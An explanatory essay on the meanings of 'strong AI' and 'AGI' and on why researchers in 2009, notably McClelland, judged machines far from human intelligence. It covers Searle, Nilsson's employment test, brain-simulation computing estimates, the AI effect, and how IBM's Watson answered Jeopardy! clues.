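# Strong AI as a goal, and how far machines were from it in 2009

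## What "strong AI" meant, and where the field stood by 2009

Strong AI is the goal of building a machine that matches or exceeds people across the whole range of intellectual work. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have held this goal, on and off, since the 1950s. For most of that time they instead built programs that each did one kind of task, sometimes better than any person could. By 2009 these programs were widely used, and only a small minority of the field still worked on strong AI.

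The phrase itself comes from philosophy, where it first meant something different.

### Searle's thesis about minds

The American philosopher John Searle coined "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) as a label for a claim he wanted to refute. Strong AI was the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands things, and that the program thereby explains how people understand them. He did not object to weak AI, the view that the computer is a tool that lets psychologists state and test their hypotheses more exactly. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, most readers will answer no, although the story leaves this out. Schank's program could do the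 same because the group had given it a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants.

Searle's counterexample became famous as the Chinese room. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to which others, identifying them only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside treat the three batches as background knowledge, a story and questions, and treat what he hands back as answers. With practice his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough by itself for understanding.

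Some of Searle's critics replied that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. This refutes the reply only if the man must understand whatever a system inside him understands. A defender of the reply can deny that and hold that two systems now share one head. Searle objected that the Chinese system in the man's head knows only that one squiggle follows another, and that the only reason to credit it with more is that it gives the right answers, which was the evidence in dispute.

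None of this bears on how capable a machine can become. Searle granted, for the sake of argument, that the answers would be indistinguishable from a native speaker's. A machine could therefore do every job people do even if the philosophical claim, best called Searle's strong AI thesis, were false.

### The engineering sense, and narrow AI

Engineers and futurists later took over the phrase for the goal and mostly dropped the question about minds. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, used it this way in a 2005 essay for Forbes. *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) quotes his definitions, in which strong AI is "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence" and narrow AI equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks. His examples of narrow AI, already in everyday use, were software that routed phone calls, landed aircraft or helped to diagnose heart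 disease. According to the extract in the Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he thought that a functional equivalent of the brain would need about 10 quadrillion calculations a second, a hundred times what IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer then managed, and that the right algorithms would come from studying the brain. Searle would have objected that such a machine might still understand nothing, but it could be useful either way.

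The standard example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It searched through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on, examining 100 million or more positions a second. It scored the positions at the end of each line with a formula that its engineers had tuned with a grandmaster's help, then played the move that led to the best score it could force. Searching ahead is a general method, but the chips, scoring formula and library of openings were specific to chess. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) observed in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that Deep Blue could not readily apply its skill to other problems unless people substantially reprogrammed it.

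Earlier researchers had expected a chess champion to mean more for machine intelligence. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, collects some of their statements. In 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976 the British mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machines to the brink of surpassing human intelligence. Newell and his co-authors had acknowledged that there might be a trick that was to human thought what the wheel is to the leg. It would be very effective at chess, and perhaps quite simple, but would teach nobody anything about thinking. They saw no such trick in sight, though Deep Blue's fast search was arguably one.

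Engineers might try to reach strong AI by combining many programs like Deep Blue. MIRI considered such a system, a "Kludge AI" made from the best narrow programs of its day. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. People are also good at a few things and poor at most, so an uneven profile does not rule out general intelligence. But the Kludge AI could not handle a more or less arbitrary problem in an unfamiliar setting, or carry over what it learned in one domain to the next.

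### How the goal got the name AGI

Kurzweil's usage left "strong AI" with two meanings, and some researchers pursuing the goal wanted another name. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, had appeared in print by 1997, when Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. That paper did not popularize the term. Its subject was war, and Gubrud feared that molecular manufacturing, or any arms industry fully automated by advanced AI, would tempt evenly matched powers to strike first.

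The term came up again, independently, around 2002. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the American AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew would cause offence. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not especially like it but thought the other options were worse. He learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later. Springer published the book with the date 2007, though Goertzel remembers the year as 2005. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives 2007 as the year he popularised the term.

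Goertzel preferred "AGI" to "strong AI" for two reasons. The natural opposite of "strong AI" is "weak AI", which seemed a needless insult to the builders of existing systems, since Deep Blue, he points out, was a rather strong chess player. The term also risked confusion with Searle's use of it. Goertzel summarises Searle's thesis as the view that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. That is looser than the original, because Searle's target was a claim about programs, not behaviour, but the risk of confusion was real. Goertzel acknowledges that "AGI" had its own defects, since no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence means. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Goertzel's own, as MIRI quotes it, is "the ability to achieve complex goals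 in complex environments using limited computational resources".

In 2026 the vagueness of the name led to a dispute over whether AGI had arrived. On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that it had become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), replied that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser interviewed several researchers for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* and found that they did not agree either. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came years earlier,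 with the first large language models, the very large neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. He argues that they were already general, though barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, an early participant in the AGI movement, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Goertzel finds that Astra speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark. Better measurements of the models would probably not end this argument, because much of it is about what "general" should require.

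### Nilsson's criterion

In 2005, Nils Nilsson of Stanford University, who had directed work on the early mobile robot Shakey, proposed a test that avoided defining intelligence. His article in AI Magazine, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", used the name that he and other mainstream researchers preferred for the goal. He claimed that machines with human-level AI would be able to do most of the tasks that people do for pay. He therefore wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must say which is which, with an "employment test". To pass, programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Researchers could then measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines perform acceptably.

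Nilsson's sample list of jobs, which the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints, includes financial examiner, computer programmer, paralegal and geographer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor. He expected some colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of those. He would ask them what they thought "human-level" meant, given that humans do all of those jobs.

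The list makes the test broader than strong AI in the usual sense, because a roofer's helper needs a body as well as a mind. The test is also harder in one way than being human because, as MIRI pointed out, probably no single person could pass vocational exams for a long list of occupations, though a machine that learned quickly and never slept might train for each in turn. Nilsson added that many present jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did, so the test should be whether machines could do a job, even if nobody has given it to them.

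Strictly, Nilsson's claim is only that human-level AI implies that machines could do most paid work. The reverse does not follow, because thousands of separate programs, one for each occupation, would also meet his criterion, though each would be narrow AI. He recognized this possibility and advised against pursuing it. He wanted researchers to build general-purpose, "educable" systems that start with a minimal (though still extensive) set of abilities, including the ability to learn, and that people can then teach to do any of the thousands of jobs.

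One reason to prefer the second route can be drawn from Nilsson's 2008 lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. It opens with Alan Turing's observation that a universal computer removes the need for a different machine for each job, because the office work of programming replaces the engineering. An educable system would in turn replace programming with teaching. It would also cope with jobs that did not exist when it was built, which a collection of special programs could not. But someone must first build a system that can learn that well, and in 2008 Nilsson did not claim to know how. He listed six broad approaches that AI had tried, including educable programs, and told his students they would have to wait and see which would succeed.

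### From Dartmouth to the first AGI conferences

Nilsson's aim was as old as the field. In 1956 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and a few others met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The proposal for the meeting was based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The field got its name there, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, and Newell and Simon presented Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in elementary logic. More successes followed, and the researchers extrapolated from them. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

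The successes had come on small, tidy problems. Nilsson's *Routes to the Summit* names some of the difficulties that commentators soon pointed out. One was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must check multiplies with every step, so a method that solves a puzzle may never finish on a real problem. Another was brittleness, the tendency of a program to fail badly just outside the cases its programmers had in mind. In the early 1970s the agencies funding the research lost faith in the general aim and pressed for useful applications.

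Funding for AI returned in the 1980s. Companies bought expert systems, programs that applied human specialists' rules of thumb, and Japan began its Fifth Generation Computer Project, a ten-year plan whose goals included a machine that could carry on a casual conversation. By the end of the decade confidence in AI had collapsed a second time, and the project never reached those goals.

AI researchers entered the 1990s with a reputation for promises they could not keep, and many stopped mentioning human-level AI at all. Anyone who talked about building thinking machines was considered "a nutcase", Goertzel told Musser. The field turned to sub-problems with results that others could check, such as speech recognition and product recommendation, and won commercial success and academic respect. According to Nilsson, AI's tools had become so useful that many researchers left the pursuit of human-level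 AI to work on problems in biology, business and defence. In a 2008 lecture, he complained that people were applying AI's large and growing stock of technical tools in one field after another, while little work was under way toward human-level AI.

The revival was small. The first conference on AGI met in Memphis in March 2008 and the second in Arlington, Virginia, a year later. Around the same time John Laird and Pat Langley, two established researchers on cognitive architectures (fixed designs for memory, reasoning and learning, meant to work for all tasks), organised workshops in Ann Arbor and Tempe on how to evaluate human-level AI. Adams and colleagues, whose own work grew out of these meetings, thought the greatest obstacle was the lack of a common framework for comparing results. Each group had its own architecture and demonstrations, and nobody could say which was ahead. Nilsson reported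 that most researchers still pursuing human-level AI expected to need a combination of approaches, and that reaching it might take another fifty years or longer. The psychologist James McClelland, who had spent his career on neural networks, also explained in 2009 why he thought machines were still far from human intelligence.

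## Why researchers in 2009 thought machines were far from human intelligence

In the 1980s, McClelland and David Rumelhart led the revival of neural networks, which are programs that imitate brain cells in a simplified way. Many small units pass signals to one another, and the program learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. Their 1986 book, *Parallel Distributed Processing*, opened with the question of why people are smarter than machines. In *Is a Machine Realization of Truly Human-Like Intelligence Achievable?* (February 2009), McClelland asked whether people were still smarter than machines.

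McClelland thought machines were still far from human intelligence, although computers had improved enormously. A desktop machine of 2009 was several million times faster than the IBM 704 of 1954, at about a thousandth of the price. The 1986 book had listed tasks that people did far better than computers, including perceiving objects in natural scenes, understanding language, making plans and acting in ways that suit the context. McClelland saw progress on all of these and expected more. One neural network, for example, had matched people at judging whether a briefly flashed picture contained an animal. But he doubted that anyone would claim human-like performance yet. The journalist Robert Boyd found the same view when he surveyed robotics that April. In *Robots are narrowing the gap with humans*, Boyd (2009) wrote that a truly intelligent machine remained "far beyond human ability".

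### The argument and the bridge table

McClelland argued that existing systems were narrow, that they could not use information from outside their domain, and that the intelligence they displayed came largely from their programmers.

His example of narrowness was the bridge program on his computer, which played three hands while he played the fourth. It played fairly well but ignored things a human player would notice. He illustrated this with a story he had heard, perhaps in a seminar that the philosopher Jerry Fodor taught in 1982.

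On the last deal at a bridge club, Dave, an expert, has bid six hearts, which commits him to winning twelve of the thirteen tricks. Al, another expert, has finished at his own table, so he walks over, looks at everyone's cards and stays to watch. When Dave's partner lays down his hand, the contract looks easy, but after a trick or two Al is still there. Dave reasons that Al would have lost interest if the hand were as simple as it looked, and asks himself what could go wrong. He can see only one danger, which would ordinarily seem remote. He guards against it and makes his contract. His opponents complain to the club's director, who can do nothing because Al never said or did anything.

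The bridge program could not have done this, because it had no means of detecting Al and could not have used the fact of his presence even if someone had supplied it. McClelland considered the obvious fix, a rule telling the program always to check whether anything in the situation hints at an unexpected complication. But because "anything" has no limits, the program would constantly have to work through every inference from every feature of its surroundings, and he doubted that the mind solves the problem that way. The second premise is therefore more serious than the first, because programmers can always extend a narrow program to one more domain but cannot list in advance everything that might matter.

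Deciding beforehand what is relevant is a real difficulty, most directly for programs that work through explicit rules one by one. McClelland's alternative was a neural network, in which many influences can act on a unit at once, so nobody has to decide beforehand which are relevant. He explained this with the word "bat" in *The Emergent Mind*, a 2025 podcast interview from the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute. Evidence that somebody is standing at the plate in a baseball game favours the wooden bat over the flying animal, and no rule about baseball is needed. In 2009 no network did this across everyday life.

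McClelland's third premise responded to the example of chess. In 2006 a program called Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, but it had not learned to play chess. Some very clever people had spent a great deal of time and money building it, and McClelland thought one could easily argue that its play reflected only their programming, combined with brute force and table lookup. He did not take a strong position on whether this was true of AI in general, but he saw a good case for saying that in most AI "the real intelligent agent" was still the person who wrote the program.

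This premise mostly explains why the systems were narrow, because programmers had to rework a system when its job changed. Taken alone, it implies little about what machines can do, since a program that owed all its skill to its programmers might still do every job that people do.

### Whether only computing power was missing

One might reply that the programs were limited because the computers were too small. Boyd reported that the trillions of changing connections in a brain exceeded the capacity of the largest supercomputers. McClelland worked the comparison out. The human brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between its cells. If each one multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection about 1,000 times a second, the brain performs

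10^15 × 10^3 = 10^18 operations a second.

Only some synapses are active in any given millisecond, which makes the estimate too high, but it also leaves out everything else that brain cells do, which makes it too low. McClelland kept the round number. IBM and Sun both claimed in 2007 to have passed 10^15 operations a second, or one petaflop. Such a machine would still be a thousand times too slow, so it would need 10,000 minutes, or about a week, to simulate ten minutes of human thought. If speeds kept doubling every two years, they would increase a thousandfold in about twenty years, and supercomputers would reach 10^18 operations a second, or one exaflop, before 2030.

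He said machines might then capture the full range of human thought, but he thought it pretty clear that more computing power would not be enough by itself. Nine months later, IBM showed what computing power could achieve without a theory of how to use it.

### IBM's cat-scale simulation

In November 2009 a team under Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation of about 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. It ran on Dawn, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors. According to Modha (2009), the model exceeded the scale of a cat's cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, and was about 4.5% of the scale of a human one. He wrote that it ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, and in one place gave the figure as 83 times slower. Vu (2009) described this as "near real-time", which overstates its speed, in *First Full-Scale Simulation of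 Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*, a press release from Berkeley Lab, which took part in the project.

These figures roughly agree with McClelland's estimate. Dawn ran at about half a petaflop, so simulating a complete human cortex at full speed would take roughly 0.5 × 83 ÷ 0.045, or about 920 petaflops, which is very nearly 10^18 operations per second. The close agreement is partly luck, since the 4.5% refers to the cortex alone and McClelland was counting the whole brain, but two quite different methods gave the same order of magnitude. Modha's team estimated that the simulation would need a little over an exaflop and, extending the trend in supercomputer speeds, expected that to be available in 2019.

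The work won a Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards achievements in high-performance computing. It also infuriated Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who led a rival simulation project, Blue Brain. Within days he wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, copying in reporters, and called the announcement a scam. Sejnowski (2010) explained in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* that the dispute was about what it means to model a cat's brain. Modha's neurons were cell bodies that emitted simplified spikes, while Markram's had branching fibres and the channels through which real neurons pass electrical signals. In The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009), Markram says that Modha's version left out "99.999% of the brain".

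Modha had been more careful than the press coverage of his work. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he repeatedly told journalists that he had made a cat-scale simulation, not a cat brain. Markram was in a weak position to complain about publicity because he had promised that same year to simulate a human brain within ten years. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung thought Markram's accusation cast doubt on both projects. He argued in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and call the result a brain, and that Markram had no well-defined criterion for success either.

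The two camps had little to disagree about in how the simulations behaved. When Modha's team gave their model a stimulus, activity spread through its simulated layers much as it does in recordings from real brains. At other times the model alternated between active and quiet periods, as a brain does in sleep, but it did nothing more. "The cat (-scale simulation) does not chase the rat," Modha wrote, adding that neuroscience could not yet explain how to wire up a system that thinks. Sejnowski thought both groups' simulations were far more like sleep rhythms or epilepsy than anything a cat does, partly because they had no senses and could not move.

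The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about three hundred neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between them. Yet when Seung wrote, nobody had come close to simulating its whole nervous system. Computers were fast enough, but nobody had good models of the individual neurons. McClelland was therefore right that speed would not be enough to copy a brain, though this doesn't settle what speed might do for a system that learns.

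In May 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first supercomputer in the TOP500 ranking to pass 10^18 operations per second, or one exaflop. TOP500's *ORNL’s Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) reported its score as 1.102 exaflops. China may have reached an exaflop first. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) noted that, by many accounts, China already had two such machines, one of them more than a year old, but neither had entered the ranking. IBM's predicted date was three years too early, while McClelland's prediction of "before 2030" was correct. By November 2026, five machines on the list had reached an exaflop, and the fastest, LineShine in Shenzhen, ran at 2.198 exaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

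### The four advances McClelland asked for

McClelland thought four kinds of progress were necessary besides speed: a theory of the task, better algorithms, a new architecture, and some equivalent of upbringing and education.

McClelland used "a theory of the task" to mean knowing what information the environment contains and how a system could best use it. For example, when a line segment sticks out from each side of an object, a viewer has to judge whether the two are parts of one edge that continues behind it. Researchers had modelled this judgement with rules that seemed intuitively right, such as preferring the least curved connection. Geisler and Perry then measured how often such segments belonged to one edge in photographs of natural scenes. The frequencies did not quite fit any existing model, but people's judgements followed them. McClelland took this as a sign of how much remained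 to be understood, since this was one tiny question about vision.

He also described a disagreement about what a learning system should aim for. Some researchers wanted it to extract an explicit, structured model of its environment. Others wanted it to predict as well as possible and to develop whatever internal model it needed implicitly, as a neural network does. Large language models are trained to predict the next word, which is the second approach. McClelland said in the 2025 interview that any rules they pick up stay latent in the connections. Later progress therefore needed a good choice of goal but much less theory than he had expected, since nobody first worked out what information a billion sentences contain.

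Strong AI certainly needed algorithms, and in 2009 there were two main families. One searched among possible explanations by random sampling. The other, which later prevailed, repeatedly adjusted each connection in the direction that reduced the error. In his later slides, *Capturing Intelligence in Brains and Machines*, McClelland observed that modern AI runs on the principles his group had set out in the 1980s, which the field had abandoned around the turn of the century. He singled out one major innovation, attention. For each piece of a text, the network scores the other pieces for relevance and blends them in proportion to their scores. This comes surprisingly close to what the bridge story seemed to rule out, because the network compares everything in its input fast enough to be useful, although Al's lingering would still have to be part of that input.

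The success of machine learning also refuted a more pessimistic argument. In *A.I. Gone Awry*, published in Skeptic magazine, the computer scientist Peter Kassan argued that faster hardware could not help because the trouble lay in the software. He estimated that even at one line of code per synapse, a program to simulate the human cortex would be 25 million times longer than Microsoft Windows, and that the chance of finishing it was effectively zero. He conceded that the program itself might be fairly simple, with all the complexity in the data, but thought the distinction unimportant. It was decisive, because engineers write a fairly short learning program and training sets the strengths of the connections.

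"Architecture" in McClelland's list covered both the overall design of a mind and the hardware. Many designers of cognitive architectures combined explicit symbols with something like a neural network, whereas he expected a system with no built-in symbols, in which symbolic reasoning would emerge from the activity of the units. Large language models are closer to his picture than to theirs. On hardware, he thought the conventional computer might give way within a decade to truly parallel machines, and pointed to chips modelled on the brain. Parallel hardware did take over, but in the form of graphics processors. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports an estimate by the research company Epoch AI that the biggest known AI data centres have the computing power of 15.8 million Nvidia H100 graphics processors.

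His last requirement has held up worst. Care, culture and schooling shape human abilities from the first months of life, and McClelland suspected that human-like machines would need the same influences. He was still thinking along these lines a decade later, when he and his co-authors argued in *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (2019) that the next systems should tie language to the senses, action and memories of earlier situations. Developers of language models mostly used more text instead. McClelland now estimates that a model trains on about 100,000 times as much language as a person meets in a lifetime. The models get human culture second-hand, through text that people wrote, without being brought up by anyone.

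The list underrated scale. McClelland had asked how much computing power it would take to run a mind at full speed, but computing power turned out to matter at least as much for training one. Networks built on the principles of the 1980s did far more once researchers could train them on vastly more data.

### The AI effect

McClelland's dismissal of Deep Fritz may be an example of what researchers call the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that this was not thinking. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists arithmetic, memory, chess and theorem proving as abilities that stopped being used as signs of intelligence once machines did them better. According to *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), critics still say that trying out large numbers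 of possibilities is not intelligent, that the intelligence belongs to the programmers, or that the system fails if someone modifies the task. McClelland had made the first two objections to Deep Fritz. Some critics discounted achievements in advance. Boyd quotes Mitch Kapor, a well-known figure in computing, who could imagine a machine winning the quiz show Jeopardy! or getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, because these relied on retained facts, but thought true imagination far less likely.

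If critics stop treating a task as a test of intelligence as soon as a machine masters it, no result could show that machines have caught up, and we learn nothing about machines from the claim that they are far behind. This is a serious objection to any argument like McClelland's.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gave the best answer to McCorduck's complaint. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it through a general ability that would also have served for many other skills. A chess program can reach the same skill without any such ability, because its builders supplied what it needed. The intelligence lay in the process of making the program, and McCorduck's complaint rests on confusing that process with its product. So no single skill can demonstrate intelligence, except the skill of learning a wide range of new tasks. The history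 of chess programs supports Chollet. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* notes that the methods that won at chess proved of little use for real-world problems.

So the AI effect weakens part of McClelland's case. His complaint that Deep Fritz used brute force and table lookup matters little if the question is what machines can do, since a machine that used brute force to do everything people do would still have reached strong AI. His complaint that such programs could not transfer their skill to other tasks still holds, because anyone can test it. He also had not changed his criteria in response to chess programs, since his list of things that people do better dated from 1986, eleven years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and did not include chess.

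In February 2026 four academics, including the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, argued that this testable complaint was no longer true. They answered yes to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They proposed three levels of evidence, which Johnson summarised for the University of California. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They held that the leading language models already met the first two levels, and that most people could not meet the third.

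In October 2025, McClelland gave a talk under the old question, *Are People Still Smarter than Machines?* He told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, in *New book sheds light on intelligence in humans and machines*, that people are still smarter in many ways, but his reasons had changed. He no longer stressed the narrowness of machines or the programmer's hidden role. He mainly argued that people learn from far less data, and that signals in the brain run in both directions while those in today's networks run mostly from input to output.

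This is partly an example of the AI effect in McClelland himself, but Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills in 2019, so the standard predates the models that fail it. It is a fair standard for deciding whether machines learn as people do. It has less bearing on strong AI as an engineering goal, and none on Nilsson's employment test, which measures only whether the machine can do the job.

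## Answering quiz questions: IBM's Watson

In April 2009 IBM announced that it was building a machine, Watson, to win at the American quiz show Jeopardy!, one of the feats that Kapor had discounted in advance. Watson, named after an early IBM president, was meant to attract as much attention as Deep Blue and also be useful to businesses, which keep much of their knowledge in documents that keyword search handles badly. According to Scientific American's *IBM readies supercomputer to face off against Jeopardy! contestants*, IBM had been refining it for almost two years and hoped to hold the final match in 2010. Early results were uneven. At a demonstration, a New York Times reporter watched Watson identify Lebanon from its neighbours and dimensions, and moments later mistake a "sheet" for a fruit with high confidence.

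David Ferrucci, who led the Watson project, recalled in NASA's ASK Magazine that IBM executives had offered the idea of a quiz-playing machine around the company for several years and that most people thought it impossible. His group's feasibility study, at the end of 2006, concluded that building one would take three to five years.

### The game and what IBM left out of it

Jeopardy! contestants hear a clue in the form of a statement and must name the thing it describes, phrasing their answer as a question. A board holds 30 clues, five in each of six categories. After the host reads a clue, the first of the three contestants to press a button may answer. A right answer earns the clue's dollar value, and a wrong one loses the same amount. On a few clues, called Daily Doubles, the contestant who picked the clue must bet and then answer alone. The game ends with Final Jeopardy, a single clue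 on which everybody bets. In *Building Watson*, the team's main technical account, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) estimated that a champion-level machine would have to attempt about 70% of clues, get more than 80% of those right, and answer each within three seconds.

IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out two kinds of clue. One kind needed pictures or sound, such as a clue that showed a bomber and asked for its name. The other needed spoken instructions. In the category "Decode the Postal Codes", the host would explain that each word joined two postal abbreviations and that contestants had to name the states, so "Vain" gave Virginia and Indiana. Leaving these out made Watson a less general contestant than its human opponents, because people can learn a new game from one explanation. Nilsson wanted an educable machine to have a similar ability.

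Watson still had to answer puzzles that needed no explanation. In the Rhyme Time category, for example, a clue about where Pelé stores his ball has the answer "soccer locker". Only 2 or 3% of clues are puzzles, but they usually fill a whole category, and missing all five can lose a game.

The range of topics was a bigger difficulty. Most clues contain a word for the type of thing wanted, such as "country", "film" or "maneuver". In a random sample of 20,000 clues, the team found 2,500 different words of this kind, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the sample. Hand-built databases for the popular types would have missed more than half of the clues. Watson used existing databases, but it could look up the answer directly for fewer than 2% of clues. For nearly all the others, it had to find the answer in ordinary text.

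### Measuring a contestant

Because a contestant may stay silent, the team needed two measures. Percent answered is the share of all clues that a player attempts, and precision is the share of those attempts that are right. A machine that attaches a confidence to each answer can trade one for the other by changing the confidence it requires before buzzing. Suppose its best answer is right on 40 clues out of 100. If its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, it can attempt the 50 clues where it is most confident and get 40 of them right, a precision of 80%. If its confidence carries no information, its precision stays at 40% however few clues it attempts.

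IBM already had a question-answering system, PIQUANT, which four people had developed over six years. It was among the top three to five systems at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which ran the field's standard evaluations, and answered about 33% of the questions there correctly. After the Watson team spent four weeks adapting it to Jeopardy!, it answered 13% of 500 past clues correctly. OpenEphyra, a system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, answered 45% of one year's TREC questions but fewer than 15% of Jeopardy! clues. TREC was much easier because its questions were simpler and systems could use the web and had a week to answer 500 questions.

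To set a human standard, the team analysed nearly 2,000 past games, including the 74 that Ken Jennings won in a row in 2004. The table compares these results with the machine's, using figures from Ferrucci and colleagues.

| Player | Percent answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, all clues | 100% | 13% |
| PIQUANT, its most confident answers only | 5% | 47% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
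| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical Jeopardy! winner | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings | 62% | 92% |

The human and machine figures are not quite comparable, because a person's percent answered includes only the clues on which he beat two rivals to the button, while Watson's was calculated without rivals. Jennings got about 57% of all clues right (0.62 × 0.92) against two opponents. Watson in 2010 would have got about 60% right (0.70 × 0.85) without opponents, so it was not yet clearly his equal.

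The team spent many months trying to combine published methods, with little effect, before it adopted a new design called DeepQA in the last quarter of 2007. By September 2008 the system could answer more than half of all clues correctly. By the end of that year, a few months before the public announcement, it could answer 70% of clues and get 70% of those answers right, but it needed two hours per clue on a single processor. The team tested new versions in May and October 2009 and in April 2010, and reported steady gains, which slowed as only the hardest or rarest kinds of clue remained. By the time of the 2010 paper, Watson was winning 64% of its practice games against former contestants.

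### How DeepQA answered a clue

The team loaded encyclopedias, dictionaries, newspaper articles, literary works and other texts into Watson's memory in advance. A program enlarged this collection by finding related web pages and keeping their most informative passages. During a game Watson had no connection to the internet.

One of the team's examples was the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". The system began with question analysis. It parsed the clue's grammar and looked for the word giving the type of answer, here only "he". It also looked for the focus, the part of the clue that the answer would replace. Replacing "he" with a name turns the clue into a statement that the system can check against its texts. The system could also split a clue that had several parts. To find the northernmost of the four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States,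 it would first look for the four countries and then for the one farthest north.

Next the system generated candidate answers by running several kinds of search over its texts and databases and pulling names and titles out of the results. This produced several hundred candidates, among them Nixon, the right answer. At this stage the designers cared more about including the right answer than about excluding wrong ones, because later steps could not recover an answer that the search had missed. For about 85% of clues, the right answer was in the top 250 candidates.

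Examining hundreds of candidates closely would have taken too long, so Watson next applied a soft filter, which ran quick tests such as estimating how likely a candidate was to be the right type of thing. About 100 candidates went on to close examination, and the others went straight to the final ranking.

For each remaining candidate, the system searched its texts again for the candidate's name alongside the words of the clue. It found passages such as "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than 50 programs, called scorers, then rated how well this evidence supported each candidate. One scorer counted the words that the clue and the passage shared, giving more weight to rare words. Another measured the longest similar stretch of text, such as the date. Both gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score, because the passage contains both names. A scorer that compared grammatical structure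 gave Ford a lower score, because the correct answer was the person pardoned, and in the passage that person is Nixon.

Other scorers checked dates, geography or the reliability of the source. One clue described a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594. The leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a check on dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

The system then merged candidates that were different names for the same answer, such as Abraham Lincoln and Honest Abe, and combined their scores. Finally, it ranked the candidates and estimated the probability that the best one was right. A machine-learning program set the weights of the scorers by running the system on past clues whose answers were known, and it used different weights for different kinds of question. A separate strategy program used the estimated probability, together with the state of the game,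 to decide whether to buzz.

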